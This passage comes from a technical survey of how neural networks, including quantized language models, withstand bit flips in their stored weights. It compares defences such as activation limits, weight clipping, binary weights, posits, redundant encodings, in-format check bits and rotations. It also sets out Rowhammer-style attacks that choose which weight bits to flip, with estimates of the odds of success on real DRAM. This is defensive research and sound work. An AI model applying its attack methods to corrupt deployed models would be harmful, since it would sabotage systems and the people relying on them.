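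The method relies on most operations in a network being monotone, meaning that a larger input error produces a larger output error. An error that is large at the output must therefore have started large. Cutting a large value back to its limit reduces the effect of a high-bit flip to that of a low-bit flip, which networks usually tolerate.

Chen and colleagues found that limiting only the activation functions was not enough, because a fault can grow in the operations between them. In their example, one activation function has a limit of 10 and the next has a limit of 1,000, with pooling and a convolution in between. A fault in the pooling step could turn a 2 into 1,000 before the next limit applied.

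Ranger, which limits the range of activations, was tested on eight networks with one bit flipped per run. The share of faults that corrupted the output fell from 14.92% to 0.44% among the classifiers and from 23.76% to 2.49% among the driving models. In one case, a fault changed a steering angle from 156.58° to −46.47°, and Ranger brought it back to 156.91°. The limits added about 0.5% to the computation and did not lower accuracy. On new data, normal values exceeded VGG16's limits in only 5 of 50,000 cases, which suggests ReLU-A's limits would also rarely interfere.

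These success rates do not apply directly to stored weights. Chen and colleagues assumed that error-correcting codes protect the memory, so each fault changed one intermediate result once. The results for VGG16 with ReLU-A better show how much limits help when a weight stays corrupted.

### Errors within the limits

Range restriction cannot correct a flip that leaves every number inside its normal range. A weight check therefore misses sign flips and attacks that keep float32 weights within their original distribution. The activations may also stay within their normal range. For example, the edge filter with one negated weight outputs 2 on evenly bright areas, but the intact filter reaches 4 on a real edge, so an activation limit of 4 leaves this error unchanged.

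In int8, the format already limits the activations as well as the weights. The quantizer usually runs the model on sample inputs and sets the activation scale so that the largest value maps to the largest code, 127. If that value is 6.35, each step is 6.35 / 127 = 0.05, and no activation in the layer can exceed 6.35. Ranger would record nearly the same maximum from similar inputs.

Abumandour and colleagues confirmed this by adding Ranger's limits to their six int8 CNNs and repeating their attack with the same flips. The success rate did not change for any of the six. In 91% of the activation layers, Ranger's limits were the smallest and largest values that int8 could already represent, so a channel that a damaged bias has pushed to the end of that range stays there.

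The researchers then tried stricter limits, setting a separate one for each channel of every operation's output, including the logits. A channel that normally stays below 1 could no longer rise to the 6.35 that its layer allows. This reduced the share of successful attacks from 89.8% to 66.5% in ResNet50, but the share remained between 96.8% and 100% in the other five networks.

Even a strict limit can't restore the information in a channel that is stuck at its own maximum, and up to 32 flips can disable many channels. The output layer also remains vulnerable. If a damaged bias holds one class's logit at the highest value it normally reaches, that class will score higher than the correct one on most images.

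### Loose limits in language models

Outlier activations make range limits less effective in language models. Suppose a layer has 4,096 activations, one of which is normally 1,000 while the others are about 1. A single limit for the whole layer must then be at least 1,000. If a bit flip in a bfloat16 weight sends one of the ordinary activations to 10^36, the limit reduces it only to 1,000. If the next layer's weights have a standard deviation of 0.1, the damaged activation shifts a typical sum in that layer by about 100, while all the ordinary activations together contribute about 6. Normalization between the two layers would shrink both figures by the same factor.

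Outliers of roughly this size occur, for example, in the super experts of Qwen3-30B-A3B. A limit of 1,000 would also miss the error in the earlier int8 example, where a bit flip in one weight at an outlier shifted a sum by 504.

Separate limits for each channel would be much tighter. Storing them in a 16-bit format would take about 8 kilobytes per layer, and a limit of 5 on an ordinary channel would reduce the error in the next layer's sums from about 100 to 0.5. This works only if the outliers always appear in the same channels. If an unusual prompt produced an outlier in another channel, the limit would remove a value the model needs.

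These figures are calculated rather than measured, because Abumandour and colleagues did not test range restriction on their four language models and Chen and colleagues worked mainly with convolutional networks. The calculations suggest that weight checks suit language models better than activation limits do. Weights are the same for every prompt, so their recorded limits are exact and the check never rejects an undamaged weight.

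### Weight clipping during training

Int8 flips already stay within the range, so the remaining option is to make the model tolerate them. Stutz and colleagues wanted to run chips at such low voltages that some bits in memory flip at random. Tolerating a bit error rate of 1% would cut the memory's energy use by about 30%. That is a severe test, because about 440,000 bits would flip in the 8-bit version of their main network, a CIFAR-10 classifier with 5.5 million weights.

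Their results show that a narrower range can make a network much more robust to bit flips. At an error rate of 0.05%, an 8-bit network was 14% accurate with one scale for all its layers and 94.5% accurate with a separate scale for each layer. Without flips, the two versions were almost equally accurate. A shared scale has to cover the largest weight anywhere in the network, so a flip in a layer of small weights can make one of them far too large.

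Weight clipping narrows the range further. After each training update, the program moves any weight above the limit down to it, and any weight below the negative limit up to it. The network learns to work within these limits, which would not happen if a quantizer clipped the weights afterwards. These are the average accuracies for the 8-bit network:

| Weight limit | No flips | 0.1% of bits flipped | 1% of bits flipped |
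|---|---|---|---|
| none | 95.7% | 94.5% | 68.0% |
| ±0.15 | 95.6% | 94.7% | 86.9% |
| ±0.1 | 95.2% | 94.4% | 91.1% |
| ±0.05 | 94.6% | 94.1% | 92.8% |
| ±0.025 | 92.9% | 92.6% | 91.8% |

A limit of ±0.15 barely reduces the network's accuracy and prevents most of the damage from bit flips at an error rate of 1%. Limits below ±0.05 reduce accuracy more than they protect it.

#### Why smaller weights alone do not help

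The benefit of limiting the weights' range doesn't come from making them smaller. Halving every weight in a layer would also halve the quantization scale, so bit flips would cause errors half the size in sums half the size. Stutz and colleagues note that this kind of rescaling usually leaves a network's decisions unchanged.

The ratio r of the largest weight to the weights' standard deviation does matter. By the earlier int8 formula, the average squared error in a sum is about 1.35r²p times the sum's average square. With r = 5, as in the example layer, this is 34p, so at an error rate of 1% the typical error is 58% of the sum's typical size. If clipping reduces r to 2, the typical error falls to 23%.

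Training moves r in this direction because it rewards confident answers, which need a large gap between the logits. When no single weight can be large, the network has to produce that gap with many weights near the limit, so an error in one of them matters less.

Stutz and colleagues tested this explanation with label smoothing, which trains the network toward only 90% confidence in the correct class. With a weight limit of ±0.15 and 1% of bits flipped, label smoothing reduced accuracy from 86.9% to 70.6%. At ±0.05 it made almost no difference, probably because such a tight limit forces the network to use many weights even for a modest gap.

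#### Training with bit errors

The researchers gained further protection by flipping bits during training. At each step, the program calculates a correction to the weights, then flips random bits in a copy of the quantized weights and calculates a second correction using the damaged copy. It applies both corrections to the undamaged weights. The flips begin only after the network has partly learned its task, because starting earlier can prevent it from learning at all.

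The table compares the methods, with a weight limit of ±0.1 wherever it mentions clipping:

| Bits per weight | Training | No flips | 0.5% flipped | 1% flipped | 1.5% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | neither method | 95.7% | 88.7% | 68.0% | 31.4% |
| 8 | clipping | 95.2% | 93.1% | 91.1% | 87.8% |
| 8 | clipping and bit errors | 95.1% | 93.6% | 92.6% | 91.4% |
| 4 | clipping | 94.7% | 92.3% | 89.4% | 84.2% |
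| 4 | clipping and bit errors | 94.6% | 93.0% | 91.7% | 90.2% |

Clipping provides most of the protection up to an error rate of 1%, and training with bit errors becomes more important above that. The 4-bit networks did slightly worse than the 8-bit ones at every error rate, and with clipping alone the gap widened as the rate rose. This agrees with the earlier calculation for codes that cover the same range.

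The flips used in training have to be random. When Stutz and colleagues trained a network with clipping on one fixed pattern of errors at a rate of 2.5%, it was 92.6% accurate with that pattern but only 38.4% accurate with random patterns at the same rate. A network trained on random flips also stayed accurate with error patterns measured on two real chips. It was 90.6% accurate on one chip at an error rate of about 2.75%, and 91.0% accurate on the other at about 1.08%, where errors tended to line up in columns.

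*Random and Adversarial Bit Error Robustness* (Stutz, Chandramoorthy and colleagues, 2021), an extended version of the work, also considers flips chosen by an attacker. Its attack uses gradients to find the most damaging bits and changes at most one bit in each weight. Up to 320 such flips reduced a ten-class classifier to chance accuracy, but a classifier trained with chosen flips kept about 74% accuracy under the same attack. Rakin and colleagues had needed a median of only 7 to 21 flips to ruin ordinary quantized ten-class classifiers. Training with clipping and random bit errors also gave surprisingly good protection against chosen flips.

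## Binary weights and flip-tolerant encodings

Clipping narrows the range of the weights, and binary weights are the extreme case. Each weight is either +1 or −1 and is stored in a single bit. Any flip therefore changes a weight by exactly 2, and no bit does more damage than another because of its position.

Bacellar and colleagues give the expected error for random flips in their Theorem 5:

E[(y′ − y)²] = 4p(1 − p) × Σ xᵢ² + 4p² × (Σ xᵢwᵢ)²

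The first part is the variance, to which each flip contributes 2² = 4. In the second part, Σ xᵢwᵢ is the undamaged sum y, so the bias is 2p × y. Random flips therefore shrink every sum towards zero by the same proportion on average, which is 2% at an error rate of 1%. This shrinkage doesn't change the sign of a sum, and many binary networks pass on only the sign.

For binary weights at a small error rate p, the mean squared error is about 4p times the mean square of the undamaged sum. This ratio was 34p for the int8 example layer, and it is about 5.4p for an int8 layer whose largest weight is only twice the standard deviation. Binary weights are therefore much more robust than ordinary int8 weights, but only slightly more robust than well-clipped ones.

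The advantage of binary weights over ordinary int8 also depends on comparing the formats at the same error rate. The advantage disappears when both have the same number of random flips, because a typical flip moves a weight by about two standard deviations in either format. An attacker who chooses the flip can move an int8 weight in the example layer by five standard deviations, but a binary weight by only two.

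### Layers that stay in floating point

Hong and colleagues report that quantization and binarization reduced the share of vulnerable parameters in an MNIST model from about 50% to 1–2%. Their 8-bit LeNet-5 had no vulnerable parameters, so the remaining 1–2% were presumably in the binarized version.

Binary networks commonly keep their first and last layers in floating point to preserve accuracy, and these layers could account for nearly all the remaining vulnerability. In LeNet-5 they hold 1,006 of 61,706 parameters, or 1.6%, but if they stay in float32 and every other parameter takes one bit, they hold about 35% of the bits. One random flip in 92 then hits a top exponent bit, which is only about three times rarer than in a pure float32 model. In larger networks, the first and last layers usually hold a smaller share of the bits.

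Hong and colleagues add that such defences often require training the model from scratch. RA-BNN (Rakin, Yang and colleagues, 2021), a binary network designed to resist flips chosen by an attacker, also requires this. Velčický and colleagues say it reportedly increases resistance to the gradient-based attack of Rakin and colleagues more than 125-fold. If an ordinary network fails after about ten flips, RA-BNN would fail only after more than a thousand. The smaller worst-case change from each flip can't explain such a large gain by itself, so the network's design and retraining probably matter too.

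RA-BNN is four times as large as its unprotected counterpart. Velčický and colleagues consider this a large overhead, but they also compare RA-BNN's size with that of a 2- to 6-bit network. The counterpart is therefore probably an ordinary binary network, which would make RA-BNN smaller than an int8 model.

He, Rakin and colleagues (2020) proposed piece-wise clustering, a milder method that pulls the weights towards two values during training without forcing them to be binary. It aims to lose less accuracy than full binarization, but it also protects less. In an 8-bit ResNet-20, it increased the number of flips needed by a factor of 2.09, which would raise the earlier median of 10 to about 21. Velčický and colleagues don't report how much accuracy either method loses.

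#### Lookup tables instead of weights

Bacellar and colleagues remove the weights altogether. In a lookup-table network, each neuron reads K binary inputs as an address and outputs the bit stored there. Their Theorem 9 shows that flipping one stored bit changes the output for only one of the 2^K input patterns. In a neuron with weights, flipping a weight changes the weighted sum whenever that weight's input isn't zero.

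The researchers describe this as an exponential reduction in errors per fault. At a fixed bit error rate, however, larger tables have exponentially more bits that can flip. The neuron reads one stored bit, which is wrong with probability p whatever the value of K. The remaining benefit is that the error can never exceed one bit. Bacellar and colleagues acknowledge that no one has yet shown that lookup tables can fully replace large convolutional networks or transformers.

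### Multiplying weights before storing them

Weight scaling, the method behind Fuengfusin and Tamukoh's float16 and float32 results, changes the stored weights without changing their number format. A program multiplies each layer's weights by a constant that brings the largest to just under 2, then divides by the same constant after reading them. The constant is about 4 for the example layer.

Without scaling, flipping the exponent bit worth 4 changes a float32 weight of 0.1 in that layer to 1.6, more than three times the layer's largest weight. With scaling, the memory holds 0.4. Apart from a flip in the top exponent bit, the worst flip changes this to 1.6, and dividing by 4 gives a weight of 0.4. Any flip outside the top exponent bit leaves the stored number below 2, so the weight stays below 0.5.

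Scaling doesn't help with the top exponent bit, which Fuengfusin and Tamukoh assume never flips in their floating-point tests. That bit is 0 in every number below 2 in magnitude, so a program could enforce the assumption with little computation by clearing the bit each time it reads a weight.

The table gives average accuracy over ten trials with random flips. In each cell, the largest stored weight is 1 for the first figure and just under 2 for the second.

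| Model | Float32, 0.1% of bits flipped | Float16, 0.1% flipped | 8-bit fixed point, 0.01% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 2.7% → 34.3% | 2.8% → 32.4% | 6.4% → 38.2% |
| ResNet18 | 14.8% → 53.3% | 23.5% → 56.3% | 32.6% → 63.9% |
| ResNet50 | 4.8% → 53.8% | 4.4% → 59.9% | 14.4% → 68.8% |
| DenseNet169 | 7.0% → 56.7% | 3.9% → 58.6% | 16.0% → 68.0% |

The gain averages 42 to 43 percentage points in each of the three formats. Fuengfusin and Tamukoh treat the first figures as the baseline, but their formula already scales the weights behind those figures to a maximum of 1. Layers that normally have smaller weights might do even worse without scaling. The floating-point networks withstood a higher error rate than the fixed-point ones, but their most dangerous bit never flipped, so the result doesn't show that they are sturdier.

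The fixed-point format is an integer code that covers roughly −2 to 2 and uses the same scale for every layer. Multiplying each layer by its own constant effectively gives that layer its own scale, so an int8 model that already has one scale per layer has little to gain from the method.

To avoid dividing every weight, Fuengfusin and Tamukoh also tried dividing only the logits, which works because a ReLU network passes a common scaling factor through to its output. Without any flips, this reduced AlexNet's accuracy from 56.55% to 54.13%. They attribute the drop to the lower precision of large floating-point numbers, but float32 has the same relative precision at almost any size. Biases left at their original size would be a more likely cause.

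No experiment tested the method against bit flips chosen by an attacker. Limiting how much a flip can change a weight does little to stop such flips, as the attacks on int8 models show.

### Posits

A posit is an alternative to floating point with a scale field of variable length. After the sign comes the regime, a run of identical bits that ends at the first different bit. In the common 32-bit version, the regime's length sets the scale coarsely, as a power of 16, and two exponent bits refine it by a power of 2. The remaining bits hold the digits. Numbers near 1 have short regimes, so more of their bits hold digits, where flips do little harm.

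The weight 0.02 is 1.28 × 16^−2 × 2^2. Its regime is 001 and its exponent is 10. These results follow from the format definition:

| Flipped bit | New weight |
|---|---|
| Sign | −55 |
| First regime bit | 9.1 |
| Second regime bit | 0.57 |
| Third regime bit | 0.0004 |
| Exponent, worth 2 | 0.005 |
| Exponent, worth 1 | 0.04 |
| First digit bit | 0.028 |

The worst flip in a posit, which hits the sign bit, is far milder than the worst in float32, but it still produces a weight of −55, 110 times the size of the example layer's largest weight. Posits write negative numbers in two's complement, so flipping only the sign bit turns a weight w into roughly −1/w, and the smallest weights become the largest in magnitude.

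*An Investigation on Inherent Robustness of Posit Data Representation* (Alouani, Ben Khalifa and colleagues, 2021) compared 32-bit posits with float32 by flipping each bit in turn and averaging the relative error. The posit had the smaller error in more than 95% of cases, and tests with two flips gave a similar result. More than 4% of the float32 flips produced NaN, while posit flips almost never produced the posit equivalent of NaN.

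The NaN rate suggests that the test numbers were unlike trained weights, which a single flip rarely turns into NaN. Alouani and colleagues also tested classifiers for heart signals and human movement. Posits gave higher accuracy every time, but the flips were in the inputs, not the weights. The study didn't cover deliberate attacks. Posits take no extra memory, but a processor needs special hardware or slower software to calculate with them.

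### Codes with several flips between valid values

In two's complement, flipping one bit of a valid code always produces another valid code. For example, flipping the top bit of the 4-bit code for 5 gives the code for −3. DeepNcode, the defence proposed by Velčický and colleagues, stores each code as a longer pattern, chosen so that any two valid patterns differ in at least three or four bits. Codes that differ only in their top bit get the patterns that differ most, because attackers favour that bit. In the 7-bit version, changing 5 to −3 takes seven flips.

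| Original bits | Stored bits | Extra memory | Fewest flips between valid patterns | Reported increase in flips needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 7 | 75% | 3 | 6.6× |
| 4 | 8 | 100% | 4 | 7.5× |
| 4 | 9 | 125% | 4 | 7.6× |
| 8 | 12 | 50% | 3 | 11.3× |
| 8 | 13 | 62.5% | 4 | 11.4× |
| 8 | 14 | 75% | 4 | 12.4× |

The method needs no retraining and leaves accuracy unchanged. With the 12-bit patterns, the attack by Rakin and colleagues needed an average of 223 flips on an 8-bit ResNet-20, up from 19. The gain is smaller when an attack changes several bits of the same weight. In a 4-bit VGG-11 with the 7-bit patterns, the gain was only 3.7-fold.

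These increases overstate the protection against an attacker who knows the scheme. Velčický and colleagues ran the attacks on unprotected models, then counted how many flips the same weight changes would take in the new patterns. An informed attacker would choose changes that take fewer flips. In the 7-bit version, moving a weight from 5 to −3 takes seven flips, but moving it to −4 takes only three and changes the weight more. The guaranteed gain over a single flip is therefore threefold or fourfold.

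Even that guarantee holds only if the decoder reports invalid patterns and does not repair them. Every possible 7-bit pattern is either valid or one flip away from exactly one valid pattern. After two of the three flips that turn 5 into −4, the nearest valid pattern is the one for −4, so a decoder that repairs errors would output −4.

Repair is much more useful against random flips, which Velčický and colleagues didn't test. If one bit in a thousand flips, about 0.8% of ordinary int8 weights have a flipped bit. With 12-bit patterns and a decoder that repairs single flips, only the weights with two or more flips, about 0.007%, would be wrong. Conventional error-correcting memory also repairs isolated flips. Hassan and Rehman put its memory overhead at 12.5%, a quarter of DeepNcode's lowest.

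Decoding ResNet-20's weights takes about 37% as long as classifying one image. Velčický and colleagues suggest decoding once every thousand runs to make the added time negligible. Between decodings, the model would use a decoded copy in ordinary two's complement, which needs its own protection.

### Check bits inside a 16-bit float

Networks barely notice small rounding errors, so a format can give up some of its digits to make room for check bits. UniCASE, the format by Hassan and Rehman, divides its 16 bits as follows:

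| Contents | Bits |
|---|---|
| Sign | 1 |
| Indicator for the upper exponent bits | 1 |
| Lower exponent bits | 4 |
| Mantissa | 5 |
| Check bits | 5 |

The indicator works because the upper exponent bits of ordinary weights take only two patterns, one for magnitudes below 2 and one for magnitudes from 2 up to 2^17. The converter replaces weights with magnitudes below 0.0001 with zero. Without check bits, flipping the indicator could multiply a weight by 65,536, as flipping the top exponent bit does in float16.

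Correcting every single-bit flip and every run of two or three neighbouring flips in a 16-bit word requires distinguishing 46 cases, but five check bits give only 32. Hassan and Rehman therefore measured how much damage a flip in each bit does and gave the most damaging bits the most protection. The format corrects all these errors in the sign, the indicator, the upper two of the four exponent bits and the check bits. It corrects only single-bit flips in the other two exponent bits and the top two mantissa bits, and leaves the last three mantissa bits unprotected.

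UniCASE uses no more memory than float16 or bfloat16. Its encoding and decoding need up to 30% fewer logic operations than full protection against the same errors. Without faults, it lowered accuracy by at most 0.4 percentage points in three image classifiers. One of these, MobileNetV2, went from 79.6% to 79.2% on photographs in 100 classes. The same model scored 1.0% in an earlier format, which stored its check bits in exponent bits that its designers assumed to be constant.

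Converting five language models left their scores unchanged on two sentiment tests. Two of the models scored 43% and 46% on these two-choice tests, below the 50% expected from guessing, so their unchanged scores are little evidence that conversion preserves accuracy. Hassan and Rehman didn't flip any bits in the language models.

The UniCASE paper tested random bit flips in image classifiers. Most were single flips, with 2% in neighbouring pairs and 1% in neighbouring triples. UniCASE stayed more accurate than two other formats with built-in check bits. The paper didn't test deliberately chosen flips. UniCASE's protection could be weak against them because the code can't reliably correct two flips in important bits that aren't neighbours, and the decoder may change a correct bit.

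Similar methods exist for 8-bit weights. Fuengfusin and Tamukoh describe one that trains a network to keep most weights small, so the bit after the sign carries no information in most of them. The method then uses these spare bits to correct one flip in every 64 bits without extra memory.

### Rotating weights away from outliers

An int8 flip does the most damage when its weight multiplies an outlier activation. Rotated Robustness, the defence by Liu and Chen, spreads each outlier over many channels so that no single weight has to multiply all of it. If X holds the activations and W the weights, the layer can calculate

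XW = (XQ)(QᵀW)

where Q is a rotation, a matrix for which QQᵀ leaves everything unchanged. The program computes QᵀW once, before quantizing the weights, and applies Q to the activations whenever the model runs.

The basic step mixes two channels, turning values a and b into (a + b)/√2 and (a − b)/√2. An outlier of 1,000 next to a 0 becomes two values of about 707. Each further step doubles the number of channels that share the outlier. After twelve steps, it contributes about 16 to each of 4,096 channels. In the earlier example, an int8 flip at such an outlier changed the sum by 504. After a full rotation, the same flip would change the sum by about 8 if the layer's largest weight stayed the same.

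Rotation alone doesn't lower the average squared error from random flips, because that error depends on Σ xᵢ², which rotation leaves unchanged. It replaces rare, very large errors with smaller, more frequent ones.

Liu and Chen also provide direct evidence that outliers cause single-flip failures. They traced three such failures, one each in OPT-125M, Llama-2-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, to the top bit of an int8 weight. The Llama-2-7B flip raised perplexity from 5.18 to about 21,800. Each weight multiplied a channel whose largest activation ranked in the top 0.3% of its layer, and ranked first in the two larger models.

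#### Random flips

The researchers ran 1,000 trials on each of four models at an error rate of 0.03%, which flips about 15.6 million bits in the 7-billion-parameter models. They counted a trial as a failure if perplexity exceeded 100.

| Model | Failures without rotation | Worst perplexity without rotation | Worst perplexity with rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.2% | 226 | 15.5 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.1% | 153 | 12.2 |
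| Llama-2-7B | 0.1% | 934 | 6.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3.4% | 32,500 | 8.4 |

No rotated model failed in 1,000 trials, but that is still compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 0.3%, so only the Qwen2.5-7B result clearly shows a lower rate. Worst-case perplexity was also lower with rotation in all four models, which is consistent with a lower failure rate.

#### Chosen flips

Liu and Chen also attacked eight models with the gradient method of Rakin and colleagues, and ran a new search on each protected model. The unprotected models exceeded a perplexity of 100 after 2 to 18 flips. With rotation, six of the eight stayed below that perplexity for all 100 flips, while OPT-125M exceeded it after 79 and Qwen2.5-0.5B after 99. This is stronger evidence than DeepNcode's converted counts, because the attacker worked with the actual rotated weights.

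To test an attacker who also knows the rotation, the researchers recreated the three single-flip failures in the rotated models. This took 1,906 bit changes in OPT-125M, 6,133 in Qwen2.5-7B and 12,197 in Llama-2-7B. Liu and Chen don't claim these figures are minimums, because an informed attacker might find a different failure that takes fewer bit changes.

QuaRot, an existing rotation method designed to make quantization more accurate, did almost as well. Five of the eight models withstood all 100 flips with either method, and Liu and Chen's version did better on the three smallest. Models that already use such rotations for quantization may therefore have some of this protection.

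The new version mixes the channels with the largest activations most thoroughly and saves time by mixing the others less. When Liu and Chen assigned the same amount of mixing to channels at random, Llama-2-7B's perplexity after 100 flips was about 181,000 instead of 5.31. On an NVIDIA H200 chip, the defence made processing a prompt take 5–14% longer and generating a token take 0.5–10% longer. It increased storage by less than 0.6%.

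That extra storage holds the channels' order, signs and mixing depths. The experiments assumed none of these values could flip. If a flip changes an entry in the channel order, the layer may read the wrong activation on every input, so a deployed version would need to protect this data as well.

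## Whether quantization works as a defence

A common claim is that quantizing a model to save memory and time also makes it harder to break by flipping bits. Several published defences rely on this, according to Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Verification of Bit-Flip Attacks against Quantized Neural Networks*. Whether it is true depends on what decides where the flips land. The table compares float32 models with 8-bit integer ones in three cases:

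| Source of the flips | Float32 model | 8-bit integer model |
|---|---|---|
| Random faults | small networks fail at a bit error rate of about 10^−5 | networks survive higher error rates |
| Attacker who knows the weights and chooses the bits | one flip | 2 to 24 flips in image and speech classifiers, sometimes one in a language model |
| Attacker who knows only the architecture and format | about 53 random flips for an even chance of damage (VGG16) | at most 24 flips in the median successful attack on high-precision tensors |

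Quantizing to integers helps a great deal against random faults and somewhat against an attacker who chooses individual bits. It does little against an attacker who targets the small tensors that stay in high precision.

### Random faults

Bacellar and colleagues compared formats on four tasks associated with MLPerf Tiny, a benchmark suite for small devices. The networks had to recognize handwritten digits, pictures of clothing and spoken keywords, and detect faulty machines from their sound. The researchers ran about 100 trials with random flips at each bit error rate.

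Float32 and float16 networks dropped to chance accuracy at an error rate of around 10^−5, although the MNIST network with 1,024 hidden units lost only about 40% of its accuracy at that rate. At 10^−3 the floating-point networks had lost about 62% of their accuracy on average, while binary networks were still usable. Integer networks withstood much higher error rates than floating-point ones.

Equal error rates favour the smaller formats because they have fewer bits to hit. The sizes below are for the handwritten-digit network, and the expected flips follow from them:

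| Format | Size | Expected flips at 10^−5 | Expected flips at 10^−3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| float32 | 795 KiB | 65 | 6,500 |
| float16 | 397 KiB | 33 | 3,250 |
| int8 | 199 KiB | 16 | 1,630 |
| int4 | 99 KiB | 8 | 810 |
| binary | 25 KiB | 2 | 205 |

The float32 network fails with about 65 flips, and the binary network still works with about 205. The binary network tolerates an error rate a hundred times higher, but only about three times as many flips. Most of its advantage in error rate comes from having one thirty-second as many bits.

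Float16 uses half as many bits as float32, but networks stored in float16 failed at about the same bit error rate because each weight still has a top exponent bit.

The researchers also tested larger convolutional networks at error rates of 1% and above. At 1%, which flips at least one bit in about 8% of FP8 weights, the accuracy of the float32, float16 and FP8 versions had already fallen to chance. The binary version fell to chance at slightly higher rates. An ordinary int8 network tested by Stutz and colleagues was still 68% accurate with 1% of its bits flipped, which suggests that integer formats tolerate bit flips better than FP8, although the networks and tasks were different.

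Yao, Rakin and Fan (2020), in *DeepHammer*, flipped 100 random bits in an 8-bit ResNet-20, and its accuracy fell by less than one percent. The network has about 270,000 weights, so 100 flips is an error rate of about 5 × 10^−5 per bit, several times the rate at which the small floating-point networks failed. The main exception to this tolerance is a model with an unusually large share of its bits in high-precision tensors, such as the speech network DS-CNN.

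### The chance of hitting exact bits

An attacker who knows the weights can work out which flips would do the most harm. The number of those flips doesn't fully measure how hard the attack is, because only some memory cells are weak enough to flip, and each chip has its own fixed set of them.

Abumandour and colleagues estimate the chance that an attacker can flip every bit on a fixed list. The attacker has tested m frames, which are 4 KiB blocks of physical memory, and a share p of their bits can flip. The r bits on the list are all on different pages of the model, and each page can go into any of m/r frames. A page is also 4 KiB, so a frame is useful only if it has a weak cell at exactly the right position. The chance that none of the m/r frames does is (1 − p)^(m/r). All r bits must flip, so the chance of success is

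(1 − (1 − p)^(m/r))^r

The formula assumes that every cell has the same chance of being weak, independently of the others.

In tests on 40 modules of DDR4, a common type of computer memory, the median was 33 flippable bits per million. One gibibyte has 262,144 frames of 4 KiB each, so at that rate about 8.7 frames have a flippable bit at any given position. An attacker who needs one exact bit therefore almost always finds a suitable frame. If the attacker needs 28 exact bits and divides the frames evenly among them, each bit has 9,362 frames and a 27% chance of a suitable one. The chance of finding suitable frames for all 28 is then 0.27^28, or about 10^−16.

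The table applies the formula to 1 GiB of the least vulnerable, median and most vulnerable modules in those tests:

| Exact bits needed | 0.11 flippable bits per million | 33 per million | 2,065 per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.8% | 99.98% | over 99.99% |
| 5 | 6 × 10^−12 | 38% | over 99.99% |
| 10 | 4 × 10^−26 | 0.4% | over 99.99% |
| 28 | 2 × 10^−84 | 8 × 10^−17 | over 99.99% |

These probabilities are very sensitive to the assumptions. The figure of 28 is the average number of flips needed to disable a ResNet-20 in an earlier experiment, but Rakin and colleagues needed a median of only 10 for their 8-bit version. At the median vulnerability, needing 10 flips instead of 28 raises the chance of success from practically zero to one in 240. Testing 16 GiB of memory instead of 1 GiB raises the chance of placing all 28 bits to about 82%.

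Binary weights make it much harder to flip a fixed list of bits. In the experiment described earlier, they raised the average number of flips from 28 to 541. Even on the most vulnerable memory module, the chance of placing that many exact bits in 1 GiB is below 10^−100.

By the formula, an int8 language model that one chosen flip can ruin has almost no protection at the median vulnerability. However, the 40 modules were ordinary computer memory, and large language models often run from graphics memory, where the share of weak cells may be very different.

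### Choosing among the bits that can flip

The calculation for a fixed list overstates the protection because an attacker can look for weak cells before choosing the bits. Yao and colleagues mapped the weak cells in a memory module, then searched only among weight bits that those cells could flip. This brought all twelve of their 8-bit models to about chance accuracy or below:

| Task | Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Fewest flips found |
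|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing pictures | LeNet | 90.2% | 10.0% | 3 |
| Spoken commands | VGG-11 | 96.4% | 3.4% | 5 |
| Spoken commands | VGG-13 | 96.4% | 3.3% | 7 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-20 | 90.7% | 10.9% | 21 |
| CIFAR-10 | AlexNet | 84.4% | 10.5% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG-11 | 89.4% | 10.3% | 3 |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG-16 | 93.2% | 10.8% | 13 |
| ImageNet | SqueezeNet | 57.0% | 0.16% | 18 |
| ImageNet | MobileNetV2 | 72.0% | 0.19% | 2 |
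| ImageNet | ResNet-18 | 69.5% | 0.19% | 24 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-34 | 72.8% | 0.18% | 23 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-50 | 75.6% | 0.17% | 23 |

Restricting the search to flippable bits added few flips to the attack. ResNet-20 took 21 flips with the restriction and 20 without it. The three ImageNet ResNets took about twice the medians of 11 to 13 flips that Rakin and colleagues found with an unrestricted search, though the two groups didn't attack identical models.

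Many different sets of bits can ruin the same model. On a real computer, Yao and colleagues attacked VGG-16 with three separate lists of 13, 18 and 20 flips, and each reduced its accuracy to about 10.8%. They also simulated a defence that makes the most damaging bits impossible to flip. After each search, they protected the bits it had found and searched again, for ten rounds, but the attack hardly weakened.

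Memory with fewer weak cells does limit this kind of search. The module had about 600,000 weak cells in 4 GB, or 17 per million bits. To imitate less vulnerable memory, the researchers kept only a random sample of those cells and repeated the attack on the four CIFAR-10 models. The third column is calculated from the number of cells, assuming they are spread evenly over the 32,768 bit positions in a page.

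| Weak cells kept | Flippable bits per million | Weight bits that at least one frame can flip | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 17 | nearly all | all four models near chance |
| 10% | 1.7 | 84% | all four models near chance |
| 1% | 0.17 | 17% | ResNet-20 still 15.75% accurate, the others near chance |
| 0.1% | 0.017 | 2% | attack fails on ResNet-20 and VGG-16, succeeds on AlexNet and VGG-11 |

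ResNet-20 is the smallest of the four models. Its weights fill only about 66 pages at 8 bits, so the attacker has few bits to choose from. In float32 they would fill about 264 pages. Quantization therefore helps here by shrinking the model and by making each flip less harmful, since in float32 flipping a single reachable top exponent bit would often be enough for the attack to succeed.

### Accepting any bit in a high-precision tensor

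CoarseHammer, the attack by Abumandour and colleagues on high-precision tensors, accepts a flip anywhere in them, so a frame offers as many chances as the page has target bits. If there are L target bits on C pages, the chance of landing at least one flip is

1 − (1 − p)^(mL/C)

The researchers calculated the chances of flipping target bits in memory with only 0.01 flippable bits per million, less than a tenth of the rate in the least vulnerable of the 40 modules. With 1 GiB of this memory, the chance of flipping one specific bit was 0.26%, but the chance of flipping at least one target bit was between 94.8% and nearly 100% for their six CNNs. The lower figure corresponds to about 1,100 target bits per page, or 35 int32 biases.

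One flip is often not enough to ruin a model, so they also simulated complete attacks. At 0.01 flippable bits per million, CoarseHammer reached chance accuracy in up to 84% of runs, depending on the network. DeepHammer, B3FA and the method of Rakin and colleagues never did. DeepHammer flipped more bits than CoarseHammer on the two least vulnerable kinds of memory, but its flips were in int8 weights and did less damage. When a relative accuracy drop of 10% counted as success, DeepHammer did better than CoarseHammer in four of 24 combinations of network and memory.

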